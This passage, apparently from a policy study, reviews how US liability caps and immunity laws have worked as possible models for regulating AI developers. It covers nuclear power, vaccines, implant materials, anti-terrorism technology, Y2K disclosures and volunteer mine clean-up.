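Economists have tried to estimate what the cap is worth. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred the chance of much larger losses from the prices insurers charged for the first layer of cover. They put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor each year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the assessments in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and cut the later figure to about $2.3 million.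 In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at roughly $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

These figures differ by a factor of almost 40 because they depend on the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened. A large reactor produces about 8 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so a subsidy of $22 million comes to less than $3 per megawatt-hour, and one of $600,000 to less than 10 cents.

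If the lower estimates are right, the cap would matter little to a company that cared only about its average costs. Companies that threatened to leave the industry would then have been either exaggerating or much more afraid of a rare, ruinous loss than its average cost would justify. McCune did talk about ruin, and a supplier has more reason to fear it than a utility does, because the supplier is paid once for a reactor but could face claims for as long as the reactor runs.

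The government's original fee was low, at $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output, or about $20,000 a year for a plant the size of Dresden. Mazuzan and Walker report that the insurance pools charged at least $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover on a power reactor. At that rate, $500 million of cover would have cost at least $500,000 a year. The comparison is crude, because the pools weren't willing to sell nearly that much cover and would probably have charged a higher rate if they had been.

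### Did the cap make plants less safe or leave victims worse off?

Holifield warned in 1956 that the Act would let private companies take undue risks with other people's lives. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover reactors in full, and he wanted to keep reactors at isolated government sites until engineers understood them better. Utilities preferred sites near cities because long transmission lines are expensive. Price-Anderson removed one reason to build farther away, but there is no good estimate of how much it affected where companies built.

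McMillan made a similar argument when he struck down the limit. He thought it encouraged irresponsibility, bore no rational relation to the possible damage and put the cost of nuclear power on whoever happened to live near an accident. Burger replied that the limit did not weaken the licensing process at all. He added that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses and might go bankrupt.

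An accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested Burger's reply less than a year later. One reactor's core partly melted in March 1979, but very little radiation escaped. Insurers gave money to families who had left the area, paid for lost wages and settled lawsuits. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover. Neither the government nor the other reactor owners had to pay anything under the Act.

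The clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the utility that owned the plant had only $300 million of property insurance. The utility lost far more than its neighbours, as Burger had predicted, and the cap on liability did not affect that loss. But the containment building worked in this accident. If it had failed, the harm to the public could have been many times greater than the loss of the plant.

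Sharing the cost among all reactors also weakens each owner's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose better training would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the accident would do $10 billion of harm to the public and cost the owner another $5 billion in clean-up and lost equipment. The training would prevent an average of $5 million a year in public harm. An owner with one reactor would save an average of $2.5 million a year on its own plant but only $50,000 in assessments, so it would turn down training that cost $4 million a year unless the regulator required it.

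The effect on victims depends on the size of the accident. Without the Act, a $10 billion accident could bankrupt the utility, and its creditors might compete with the victims for its remaining assets. Under today's rules, the victims would receive the full amount without having to prove that anyone was careless. The Supreme Court upheld the $560 million fund for much the same reason, considering it a fair substitute for uncertain claims against a company that might soon run out of money.

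That was a generous view of the fund in 1978. Environmental Law Reporter pointed out that victims of a catastrophe could have recovered ten percent of their losses or less. They also gave up the chance to collect from a rich supplier, which might have been able to pay much more than the utility. The same problem remains for the largest accidents. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 disaster, several times the American limit.

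### Why reactor owners watch each other

In the training example, the owners of the other 94 reactors would together save $4.7 million a year in expected assessments if the plant became safer. Their combined financial incentive to support the training is nearly twice that of the plant's owner. Retrospective assessments can therefore improve safety if owners can pressure each other.

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other utilities, to inspect every plant. It gives each plant a confidential grade, and chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare with the others.

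Insurance also gives utilities a reason to run their plants well. In 1980 utilities founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which now covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. Its customers own it, and it can charge them extra after large losses. NEIL considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so utilities pay more to insure a badly run plant. The federal indemnity fee never depended on how well a plant was run.

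In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Rees (1994) argues that the nuclear industry policed itself because another serious accident at any plant could have destroyed the whole industry. The timing suggests that shared liability was not the main reason. When utilities founded INPO in 1979, owners owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, and the larger assessments came nine years later. Owners then had much more to lose from public anger and new regulation, which could close plants that had never had an accident.

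American reactors became more reliable over the following two decades, and unplanned shutdowns fell sharply. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the NRC also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, and a plant that runs without interruption earns more money, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from self-regulation.

INPO's influence also had limits, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania its peer pressure worked much better after the regulator had closed the plant. Rees describes how INPO spent years privately warning the plant's owner about poor management, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harshly critical letter to the company's board, and the top executives left.

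INPO and the NRC sometimes both missed a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. Both organizations had inspected the plant while the hole was growing.

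## What happened when vaccine makers and implant suppliers withdrew over lawsuits?

Vaccine makers withheld their products in 1976 and 1984, and suppliers of implant materials did the same in the early 1990s. Nuclear companies had only threatened to stop building reactors, and Congress protected them from liability before the threat was tested. Vaccines and heart valves also protect the people who get them, so these cases are closer than reactors to that of a firm afraid to sell a safety tool.

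### 100 million doses in vats

In early 1976 a new strain of flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It looked much like the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would offer a vaccine to every American. Officials planned to buy 200 million doses from four companies and assumed the companies would charge little more than cost.

The companies had been nervous about lawsuits since 1974, when a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who caught polio after a vaccination, even though experts had testified that the vaccine probably wasn't the cause. The manufacturer, Wyeth, had packed a printed warning with the vaccine, but the court ruled that it should have made sure the warning reached the parents. The National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985) points out that the vaccine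 was given at a public clinic that Wyeth had no part in running. A company lawyer could easily conclude from such rulings that manufacturers would have to pay whatever precautions they took.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Liability*, a chapter of their history of the programme, found that insurers worried less about damages than about the cost of defending baseless claims. Actuaries had no experience to base a price on, because nobody had ever vaccinated so many people so quickly. On 8 April Merck's insurer warned the company that it did not consider cover feasible "at virtually any price". On 25 June the insurers' trade association told officials that every manufacturer's existing cover would end five days later.

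The companies went on making vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it. They accepted liability for their own negligence and wanted the government to take on all other liability. The health department couldn't agree to this by contract, because federal law bars agencies from making open-ended commitments to spend money. Merrell, which was due to make a quarter of the supply, had already broken off talks with the government in May.

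Many people in Washington thought this was a bluff. One official told Neustadt and Fineberg that companies had been leaving the vaccine business for years, for reasons unrelated to liability. Representative Henry Waxman asked whether insurers were using the threat of a pandemic to blackmail the public into paying higher rates.

Under pressure from Congress, the insurers tried to put together a policy. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's next chapter, *Legislation*, the insurers proposed three pools. Only one was a complete package, and its price was very high. The manufacturers were still interested, but the sponsors couldn't find anyone to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. By late July about 100 million doses were sitting in vats. This episode is better evidence than the nuclear companies' testimony because the insurers tried to sell the cover and failed.

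The government's low price was part of the problem. A company asked to sell a vaccine at cost would make no profit to offset even a small legal risk, so its refusal doesn't show that it would have refused at a higher price.

In early August a mysterious lung disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Swine flu was a possible cause for four days. By the time it was ruled out, a bill was moving through Congress, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

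Under the U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976), injured people had to claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturer. The government was liable on any ground that state law would have allowed against the company, including strict liability. It could then recover the money from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract, so companies still had a reason to make the vaccine carefully. In return for this protection, they had to help defend the claims and give up any profit on the vaccine.

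Insurers returned once the government had agreed to take on the claims. *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* (1979), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that insurers sold the manufacturers $220 million of liability cover for $8.7 million. The government paid the premium and also funded the first $10 million of the manufacturers' own risk.

### What the swine flu claims cost

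Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 45 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme on 16 December. Liability protection therefore restored the supply within weeks. The dispute had ruled out a start in July or August, but the delay did no harm because the epidemic never came.

Doctors had started to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, and a later one at half that. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that the vaccine's benefits would easily have outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. (Sencer ran the Centers for Disease Control, or CDC, in 1976 and had pushed for the programme.)

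By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims totaling about $3.2 billion. That June the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had announced that people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome because of the vaccine would not have to prove negligence. The government accepted liability if the illness began within ten weeks of vaccination, and contested nearly all other claims. By December 1983 it had paid more than $73 million, or less than $2 for each person vaccinated.

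The National Research Council counted only six successful claims that fell outside the ten-week rule. In one, a woman won $324,000 for an illness that doctors diagnosed six months after her vaccination. Her case depended on a biochemist whose theory several other courts had rejected, but the government's lawyer had failed to object to his testimony.

A surcharge of $2 a dose would have covered the payments, but not the cost of lawyers. The insurers could not have known this in June 1976, because nobody expected the side effect. If the side effect had been ten times as common, the payments would have been $730 million, more than three times the cover that the manufacturers eventually bought.

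Taxpayers paid the injury claims that the government accepted. The programme was too short to show how liability protection affects a manufacturer's safety research, and the CDC's monitoring uncovered the side effect. Protection may also have put some people off the vaccine. The CDC's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* describes a public belief that something must be wrong with the vaccine if its makers needed protection from claims.

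### Childhood vaccines before and after the 1986 Act

A similar dispute arose in the 1980s over DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The vaccine caused convulsions after about 1 dose in 1,750, and in 1982 an NBC documentary blamed it for lasting brain damage. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) records nine lawsuits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

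The United States had three commercial makers of the DTP vaccine. Wyeth announced in June 1984 that it would stop distributing the vaccine, and Connaught did the same in December. That left Lederle, which estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Lederle then produced two batches that failed its own standards, and the CDC asked doctors to delay booster shots for older children to save doses for babies.

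Connaught found new insurance and resumed production by April 1985, about a year and a half before Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, according to *Balancing Consumer and Industry Interests in Public Health* (Rutkow, Maggy and colleagues, 2007). The number of makers therefore fell from three to one and recovered to two without legal protection, although companies sometimes cite this shortage as proof that vaccines need it. Wyeth returned only by buying Lederle in 1994.

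The price of the vaccine was a bigger problem by then. A dose had cost less than 50 cents in 1983. In 1986 Lederle raised its list price from $4.29 to $11.40, and attributed $8 of the new price to lawsuits. By 1988 the list price was still about $11, but $4.56 of it was a new tax to compensate injured children. The manufacturer's share had fallen by about 40 per cent, and buyers were paying for injuries through the tax instead.

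Some of the $8 probably covered harm the vaccine hadn't caused. In 2006, Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 people whose brain damage had been blamed on vaccination and found that 11 had a genetic mutation linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Shavell gives a similar example of a factory that has to pay for cancers it didn't cause. The risk of such errors is one of the better arguments for keeping these claims away from juries.

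Since October 1988, people with a vaccine injury have had to apply to a federal fund before they can sue for more than $1,000. An official called a special master decides each claim. The government publishes a table that lists injuries and how soon each should appear after vaccination. Someone whose injury fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and nobody has to prove that the vaccine was defective. The fund also pays lawyers' fees for unsuccessful claims that aren't frivolous.

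The tax that funds vaccine injury compensation is now 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Congress adopted this flat rate in 1997 to replace rates that varied between vaccines. A manufacturer that develops a safer vaccine therefore pays the same tax as before, a weakness the nuclear indemnity fee shared.

The tax has at least raised enough money. In 2005 the fund held more than $2.2 billion and took in $196 million, while it typically paid out $50 million to $75 million a year. By August 2026 it had paid out about $5.6 billion in total, according to HRSA (2026), the federal health agency that runs it.

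### Can anyone sue over a vaccine's design?

The Act still allows lawsuits over badly made batches and, in some circumstances, over inadequate warnings. It was less clear whether people could sue over a vaccine's design.

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within a day and was left with lasting disabilities. After the fund rejected their claim, her parents sued, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Act bars all such claims, and that Congress had given federal agencies the job of improving vaccine designs. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, writing that this left nobody to make sure manufacturers kept up with advances in science.

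Vaccine safety improved after 1986. Manufacturers replaced the old pertussis component with a purified one that causes far fewer fevers and convulsions. US regulators approved it for older children in 1991 and for babies in 1996. But Japan had been using such vaccines since 1981, and American public money helped pay for the large trials in babies. Lederle's old vaccine stayed on the market until 1998. So a company can keep improving a product after the law shields it from lawsuits, but this history doesn't show that the legal protection caused the improvement.

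The Act probably helped researchers find dangerous side effects. It requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain reactions to the government, which set up a national database for the reports in 1990. A lawsuit can also expose a hidden danger, but only if someone suspects the vaccine and can afford to sue.

Legal protection didn't guarantee supply, though. Between 2000 and 2002 the United States ran short of vaccines for 8 of the 11 diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination. Companies had production problems, and some left the market because other products earned more.

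### Immunity in an emergency

Congress had written the 1976 law during a crisis, and in 2005 it passed a general law for future emergencies, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act. The act lets the health secretary declare an emergency, or a credible risk of one, and name the products that need protection. The immunity covers manufacturers, distributors, officials who plan a programme and people who administer the product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation*. People can sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

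The PREP Act protects manufacturers much more broadly than the earlier laws did. In 1976, the government could still make a negligent manufacturer repay what it had paid out. Under the PREP Act, manufacturers are not liable for negligence, so the main legal pressure to take care comes from the regulator, since a product generally needs some form of government approval or authorisation to qualify for protection.

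The health secretary used the Act for COVID-19 in early 2020. No vaccine maker had withdrawn, so there was no supply to restore. The government was also promising to buy hundreds of millions of doses, which makes it hard to tell how much difference the immunity made.

Pfizer and Moderna wanted an indemnity in India, but the government refused, and neither company sold its vaccine there. The country still vaccinated its people, because other manufacturers supplied most of its more than two billion doses without an indemnity.

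Americans who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them have to apply to an emergency fund, which is much less generous than the one for childhood vaccines.

| | 1986 fund | Emergency fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters at a federal court, with appeals to judges | Health officials, with no appeal to a court |
| Deadline | Three years after the first symptom | One year after vaccination |
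| Lawyers' fees | The fund pays them | Claimants pay their own |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Suing the manufacturer afterwards | Possible, within limits | Only for wilful misconduct |
| Decisions so far | 26,670 since 1988 | 7,407 on COVID-19 products |
| Found eligible for compensation | 13,310 (50 per cent) | 109 (1.5 per cent) |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable, because many people filed COVID-19 claims without a lawyer. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), officials rejected about three-quarters of the unsuccessful claims because the person had missed the deadline or hadn't sent medical records. But even among people who met both requirements and had a covered product, only about 7 per cent succeeded. Another 6,745 claims were still pending in June 2026.

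The fund has paid very little for COVID-19 injuries. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reported that it had paid nearly $6.5 million in total by June 2024, of which $6.1 million was for the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Rohde's *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* gives a total of $7.45 million for June 2026. If that also covers every product, people injured by COVID-19 products have received little more than $1 million altogether. About 270 million Americans had a COVID-19 vaccine, so this comes to about half a cent per person vaccinated, compared with more than $1.50 in 1976.

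That gap partly reflects different injuries and a large backlog, but the two laws also treated injured people very differently. In 1976 Congress moved claims to a defendant that could pay and left the grounds for suing unchanged. The PREP Act removed nearly all of those grounds and offered a fund that is very hard to use, so most injured people have to rely on their own savings or health insurance.

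### What has changed since 2025

Before he became health secretary in 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called for an end to vaccine makers' immunity, arguing that it removed an incentive to make safer products. He can amend or end the COVID-19 declaration himself, but the immunity was still in force in September 2026, according to *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, an article on the website of Robert Malone, a prominent critic of the vaccines.

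In 2026 Kennedy announced the end of the emergency authorisations for some COVID-19 products, effective December 2026 for medical devices and June 2027 for drugs and biological products. *HHS Secretary Kennedy terminates EUA authorization declarations* explains that this doesn't by itself end immunity from liability, which lasts until the end of 2029 for products that still meet the PREP Act's definition. A product that loses its emergency authorisation and has no other approval might lose its immunity too.

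Compensation may become easier to get. Erica Samp applied to the emergency fund in 2022, after an illness she blames on Moderna's vaccine, and officials rejected her claim in 2024. She sued Kennedy in May 2026 to make him publish a table of injuries presumed to be caused by COVID-19 vaccines, like the one for childhood vaccines. The health department has started work on a table, and the court has paused her case in the meantime. A table would help people who can't prove what caused their illness, but it wouldn't by itself help those who missed the deadline for claims.

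### Five cents' worth of Teflon

In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants coated with Teflon that it bought from the chemical company DuPont. Chewing broke the coating into fragments, and many patients' bodies reacted by attacking the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont.

Each implant contained about five cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont had told Vitek that it didn't make the material for medical use, and DuPont won nearly all of the lawsuits, but defending them cost more than $40 million. At about the same time, women with silicone breast implants were suing Dow Corning in even larger numbers. In the early 1990s DuPont, Dow Corning and other large suppliers stopped or severely restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. These sales were worth very little to them, and rich suppliers of minor parts have the most to lose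 by staying in the market.

The suppliers' withdrawal affected many devices besides jaw implants, because manufacturers used the same few plastics in heart valves, artificial blood vessels and pacemaker leads. Manufacturers had to show regulators that any substitute was safe, though some had stockpiled enough of the original plastics to continue production for a while.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect on invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. A recession or a change in patent law should have affected both groups, while the lawsuits threatened the supply of materials mainly for implants. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other devices. They found no significant effect on patents for the polymers that the suppliers made.

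This is the best evidence from the vaccine and implant cases that fear of lawsuits can stop useful work, because a comparison group makes other explanations less likely. It also shows how the harm can spread to firms that did nothing wrong. Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits against device makers themselves and found no fall in patenting, so losing a supplier may harm invention more than being sued.

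As with the caps on malpractice damages, though, patents don't measure safety, and some of the missing inventions might have been as dangerous as Vitek's.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998. The Act lets a company that supplies raw materials or components for an implant ask a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit before it has spent much on lawyers. The company stays in the case if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material didn't meet the specifications it had agreed to. The Act doesn't protect suppliers of silicone for breast implants.

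This exemption, unlike a general cap, leaves the device maker fully liable. The device maker chooses the material and tests the finished product, so it can do much more than the supplier to prevent an injury. The law could similarly exempt a small firm that sells one component to an AI developer.

The fall in patents shows the harm the lawsuits did, but how much of it the Act repaired is harder to measure. By 1998 DuPont had won most of its cases, and device makers had found other sources for some materials. NuSil, a smaller Californian company, had taken over much of the medical silicone business that Dow Corning gave up. A recovery in implant patents after 1998 could have come from these changes as well as from the exemption.

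Vitek's patients bore most of their own losses, because Vitek had no money and DuPont wasn't liable. The 1998 Act does little for people in that position. If a patient wins against a device maker that can't pay in full, the court can bring the supplier back into the case, but only if the supplier's own negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the injury.

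## Has legal protection brought out more safety technology and clean-up work?

Three American laws protect work whose whole purpose is to reduce a danger: selling anti-terrorism equipment, warning customers about faulty software and cleaning up old mines. These laws are the closest match to the claim about AI safety because the investment they protect is itself a safety measure, whereas people want reactors, vaccines and heart valves for their own sake.

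### What security companies told Congress

Terrorism insurance became very expensive after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In spring 2002, some federal agencies asked companies bidding for security contracts to indemnify the government if their technology failed. The House Committee on Government Reform's *Implementing the SAFETY Act* (2004) records how this affected sellers. Harris Miller, who ran a trade association for technology companies, said chief executives had told him they couldn't bid in good conscience when they were "literally betting the company". John Clerici, a lawyer speaking for the US Chamber of Commerce, said a whole division of one company had lost jobs because it had no protection.

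The complaint is plausible, since victims may sue a scanner's maker over a bomb it missed. But both witnesses represented sellers, and Clerici didn't name the company. Some of the risk also came from the government's contract terms, which the agencies could have dropped.

The House rejected, by one vote, an amendment under which the government would have indemnified sellers of anti-terrorism technology, so that taxpayers would compensate victims. Congress instead passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act in November 2002, which limits what victims can claim. Representative Henry Waxman called it "immunity instead of indemnity". Tom Davis, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had also preferred indemnity but had deferred to the Bush administration.

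### Designation and certification

A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which can grant one of two levels of protection. The lower level, designation, limits the seller's liability for claims arising from an act of terrorism to the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to hold. The higher level, certification, adds a defence that normally defeats such claims.

In the table's scenario, a scanner misses a bomb, the explosion does $1 billion of harm, and a court would otherwise make the seller pay for all of it. DHS has required $50 million of insurance.

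| Protection | Most that victims can collect from the seller and its insurer |
|---|---|
| None | $1bn |
| Designation | $50m |
| Certification | Nothing, or $50m if the seller deceived DHS when it applied |

The United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) also sets other restrictions that apply at both levels. Only federal courts can hear the claims, and they can't award punitive damages. Victims can claim for pain and suffering only if they were physically hurt, and each defendant pays only its own share of those damages. The court also subtracts any compensation that victims are due from other sources.

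The required insurance guarantees victims some money, but the Act can set a lower amount for a riskier product. DHS can't demand more cover than a seller can buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. Suppose DHS decides that a company can afford $1 million a year in premiums. If an insurer charges 2 per cent of the sum insured, that buys $50 million of cover. If the product were riskier and the insurer charged 10 per cent, the same premium would buy only $10 million, and the liability cap would be lower too.

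Once a seller has this insurance, an attack costs it little beyond higher premiums and lost business, so its reasons to take care come mostly from the insurer, its customers and the government's review. DHS checks that a product works before designating it. Before certifying it, DHS also checks that the product is safe and matches the seller's specifications.

The review protects less well against flaws that appear after approval. Waxman imagined a company that discovers its certified test for contaminated water doesn't work but keeps selling it. He thought the company would be immune. Davis replied that a product loses its protection if it doesn't perform as approved, and the DHS official at the hearing agreed. But the wording of the Act supports Waxman. A victim can overcome the defence only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller submitted to DHS, and a company that learned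 of the flaw after approval might have submitted nothing false.

Sebok (2003), a law professor, thought in *The SAFETY Act of 2002* that the Act's aim was reasonable but its treatment of victims was not. A soldier can't sue the maker of a faulty gun but does get medical care and a pension, whereas the Act gives injured civilians nothing in exchange for the claims they lose. Sebok also found it odd that a company that lied to the Department of Homeland Security keeps the limit on damages.

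### From 19 applications to more than 1,000 approvals

DHS expected 1,000 applications. By May 2004, 18 months after the SAFETY Act passed, the department had received 19 full and 83 preliminary applications and approved none, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). Nextgov's *Committee chairs air SAFETY concerns* (2004) reported that three committee chairmen had complained to the department.

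Paperwork was part of the problem. Miller told Congress that DHS expected an application to take 180 hours. His members guessed an average of about 1,000 hours in a poll he admitted was unscientific. They objected mainly to the financial questions, which DHS asked to work out whether a product would reach the market without protection. Companies also feared that their trade secrets would leak.

Another possible explanation is that many companies didn't need the Act. Sebok cited a press report that few manufacturers had applied, and inferred that many could get insurance without it. Congress had also passed a law to support the terrorism insurance market in the same month as the Act, which may have helped.

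DHS approved its hundredth technology on 11 September 2006, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Helping Business Protect the Homeland* (2007). It had made 60 of its awards in the previous year, and about 40 more applications were under review. That summer it had simplified the application form and cut the maximum review time from 150 days to 120.

By March 2017 the total number of approvals was nearly 900, or roughly 75 a year since 2006, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* (2017). HSToday reported that the total passed 1,000 about 15 years after approvals began. The programme is still running. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* lists a five-year award in May 2026 for the security programme at Petco Park, a baseball stadium in San Diego.

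### Would companies have sold these products anyway?

The number of approvals is evidence that companies like the protection, but not that they needed it to bring their products to market. DHS charges no application fee, so at $100 per hour of staff time, even a 1,000-hour application would cost only $100,000. A company might well pay that for protection on a product it would have sold anyway.

Approval is also good advertising. In *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson (2026), lawyers who help companies apply, recommend it partly as a way to win contracts. Approval also protects customers, because victims can sue only the seller. This gives an airport a reason to prefer an approved scanner and could increase demand for safety products. Galasso and Luo found the opposite when American states capped malpractice damages, but those caps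 protected doctors whether or not they bought a safer device.

DHS is supposed to consider whether the Act makes a difference, since one of its seven criteria for designation is a "substantial likelihood" that nobody will deploy the technology without protection. But two others are whether the technology is available for immediate use and whether prior government use or other evidence shows that it works. The products that best meet those two criteria are often ones that companies were already selling.

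DHS can decide how to weigh the criteria, and its practice seems to have moved towards proven products. In 2003 the official in charge, Parney Albright, said Congress could hardly have meant to protect a product that was already in use with acceptable insurance. By 2006, according to the application form, an existing or pending purchase could speed up approval. Representative Bill Pascrell worried that this would steer research money away from breakthroughs and towards equipment that was ready to sell.

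There are sensible reasons to protect existing products. In Albright's two examples, an insurer might withdraw cover from a scanner already in use, or the cost of insurance might make the scanner too expensive for poorer towns. But many of the later awards went to places rather than inventions, including Soldier Field in Chicago, shopping malls and the headquarters of Bloomberg. A football stadium would have guards and bag checks without the SAFETY Act, although the prospect of approval might have led its owners to improve them.

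The nearest thing to a test came in August 2006, when British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. DHS asked companies for ways to detect such liquids, promised SAFETY Act protection to those that applied, and had more than 40 responses within about a month. It's hard to credit the legal protection for the quick response, because every airport in the world had just become a potential customer.

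The approval counts and the testimony to Congress can't show whether legal protection led to more safety technology. Better evidence would compare similar products with and without protection, as Galasso and Luo did for implants. A study could also follow the companies that DHS turned down and count how many sold their products anyway.

### MGM and the Las Vegas shooting

On 1 October 2017 a gunman on the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a crowd at a country music festival and killed 58 people. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the concert venue. More than 2,500 people sued the company or threatened to, according to The Conversation's *MGM is suing the victims of the worst mass shooting*.

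MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation to guard the festival, and DHS had certified that company's services. In July 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 of the victims in federal court. It sought a ruling that it owed them nothing, and did not ask them for money. MGM argued that the Act protected its contractor and therefore protected MGM as the customer, as the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) explained.

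Brian Finch, a lawyer who specialises in the Act and has argued for expanding it, thought MGM was wrong. He told the ABA Journal (*MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*) that this was the Act's first test in 15 years. One difficulty was that the contractor had guarded the festival, while the gunman fired from a hotel room and many of the victims' complaints were about security at the hotel.

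The other difficulty was that the Act applies only if the secretary of homeland security decides that an attack was an act of terrorism, and the department hadn't done so. The secretary could have, because the definition covers unlawful acts that use weapons or other methods intended to cause mass injury or loss, and it doesn't require a political motive.

MGM agreed to settle in 2019, before any court had decided whether the Act protected it. The victims received $800 million, of which insurers paid $751 million. If MGM had won, the victims could have sued only the contractor, and to overcome its defence they would have had to prove fraud or wilful misconduct in its application.

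A company that buys protected equipment can't know whether a future secretary will call an attack terrorism, so the protection is worth less when the company decides whether to invest. An AI law with a similar trigger would have the same weakness. It would also put the official making the decision under intense pressure after a disaster, because that decision could determine whether the victims had a claim.

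### Admitting to the millennium bug

In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits and could have read 2000 as 1900. Companies needed to know which of their suppliers' products would fail. But a supplier that admitted a fault gave its customers evidence they could use in a lawsuit, and one that wrongly said its product was safe could also be sued.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 dealt with both fears. A company that made a false statement about its readiness was generally liable only if it knew the statement was false, meant to mislead or was reckless. If the company labelled a written statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", a plaintiff generally couldn't use that statement in court to prove that its contents were true.

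The company was still liable if its software failed, and a customer could prove the fault in another way, such as by testing the program. This resembles the remedy for the firm that avoided a $1 million test because the record would triple its damages. In 1999 Congress went further with a second law that restricted lawsuits over the failures themselves and gave companies time to make repairs before a customer could sue.

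Companies published many statements carrying the official label. It is hard to tell how many were due to the law, because the securities regulator had told public companies two months before the law to disclose their year 2000 problems, and large customers were demanding answers. Companies also faced a deadline, which AI developers do not, and it made silence unusually risky because everyone would discover the faults on the same day.

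### Volunteers at abandoned mines

By 2020, federal agencies had identified at least 140,000 abandoned mine features, such as tunnels and waste heaps, on their land. They believed that about 22,500 of these posed environmental hazards. Many leak acid and metals into streams, and the companies that left them often no longer exist. Conservation groups, local governments and mining companies have offered to help clean them up.

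A volunteer who changes the flow of water from a mine may become responsible for all the pollution that still comes out. In the 1970s a California water utility helped build ponds and a dam to catch acid runoff from the old Penn Mine. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the utility needed a permit under the Clean Water Act for the polluted water that still escaped to the river, although it had never mined there.

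Suppose a fishing club could remove 60 per cent of a mine's pollution for $500,000. If the law then required the club to treat the other 40 per cent at $300,000 a year, the project would cost $6.5 million over 20 years. The club would pay nothing if it left the mine alone, so it would not start the project.

Of the cases in this history, mine clean-up best fits the claim that legal protection brings out more work. Volunteers become liable by doing the work, even if they make no mistakes. Protecting them also takes very little from victims, who would usually have nobody to sue if the volunteers stayed away. Volunteers' behaviour before the law changed gives the claim some support too. Trout Unlimited, a conservation group, moved waste heaps away from streams but was wary of tunnels that drained polluted water, where the legal risk was greatest. Those tunnels are also more expensive to fix,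 so liability may not explain the whole difference.

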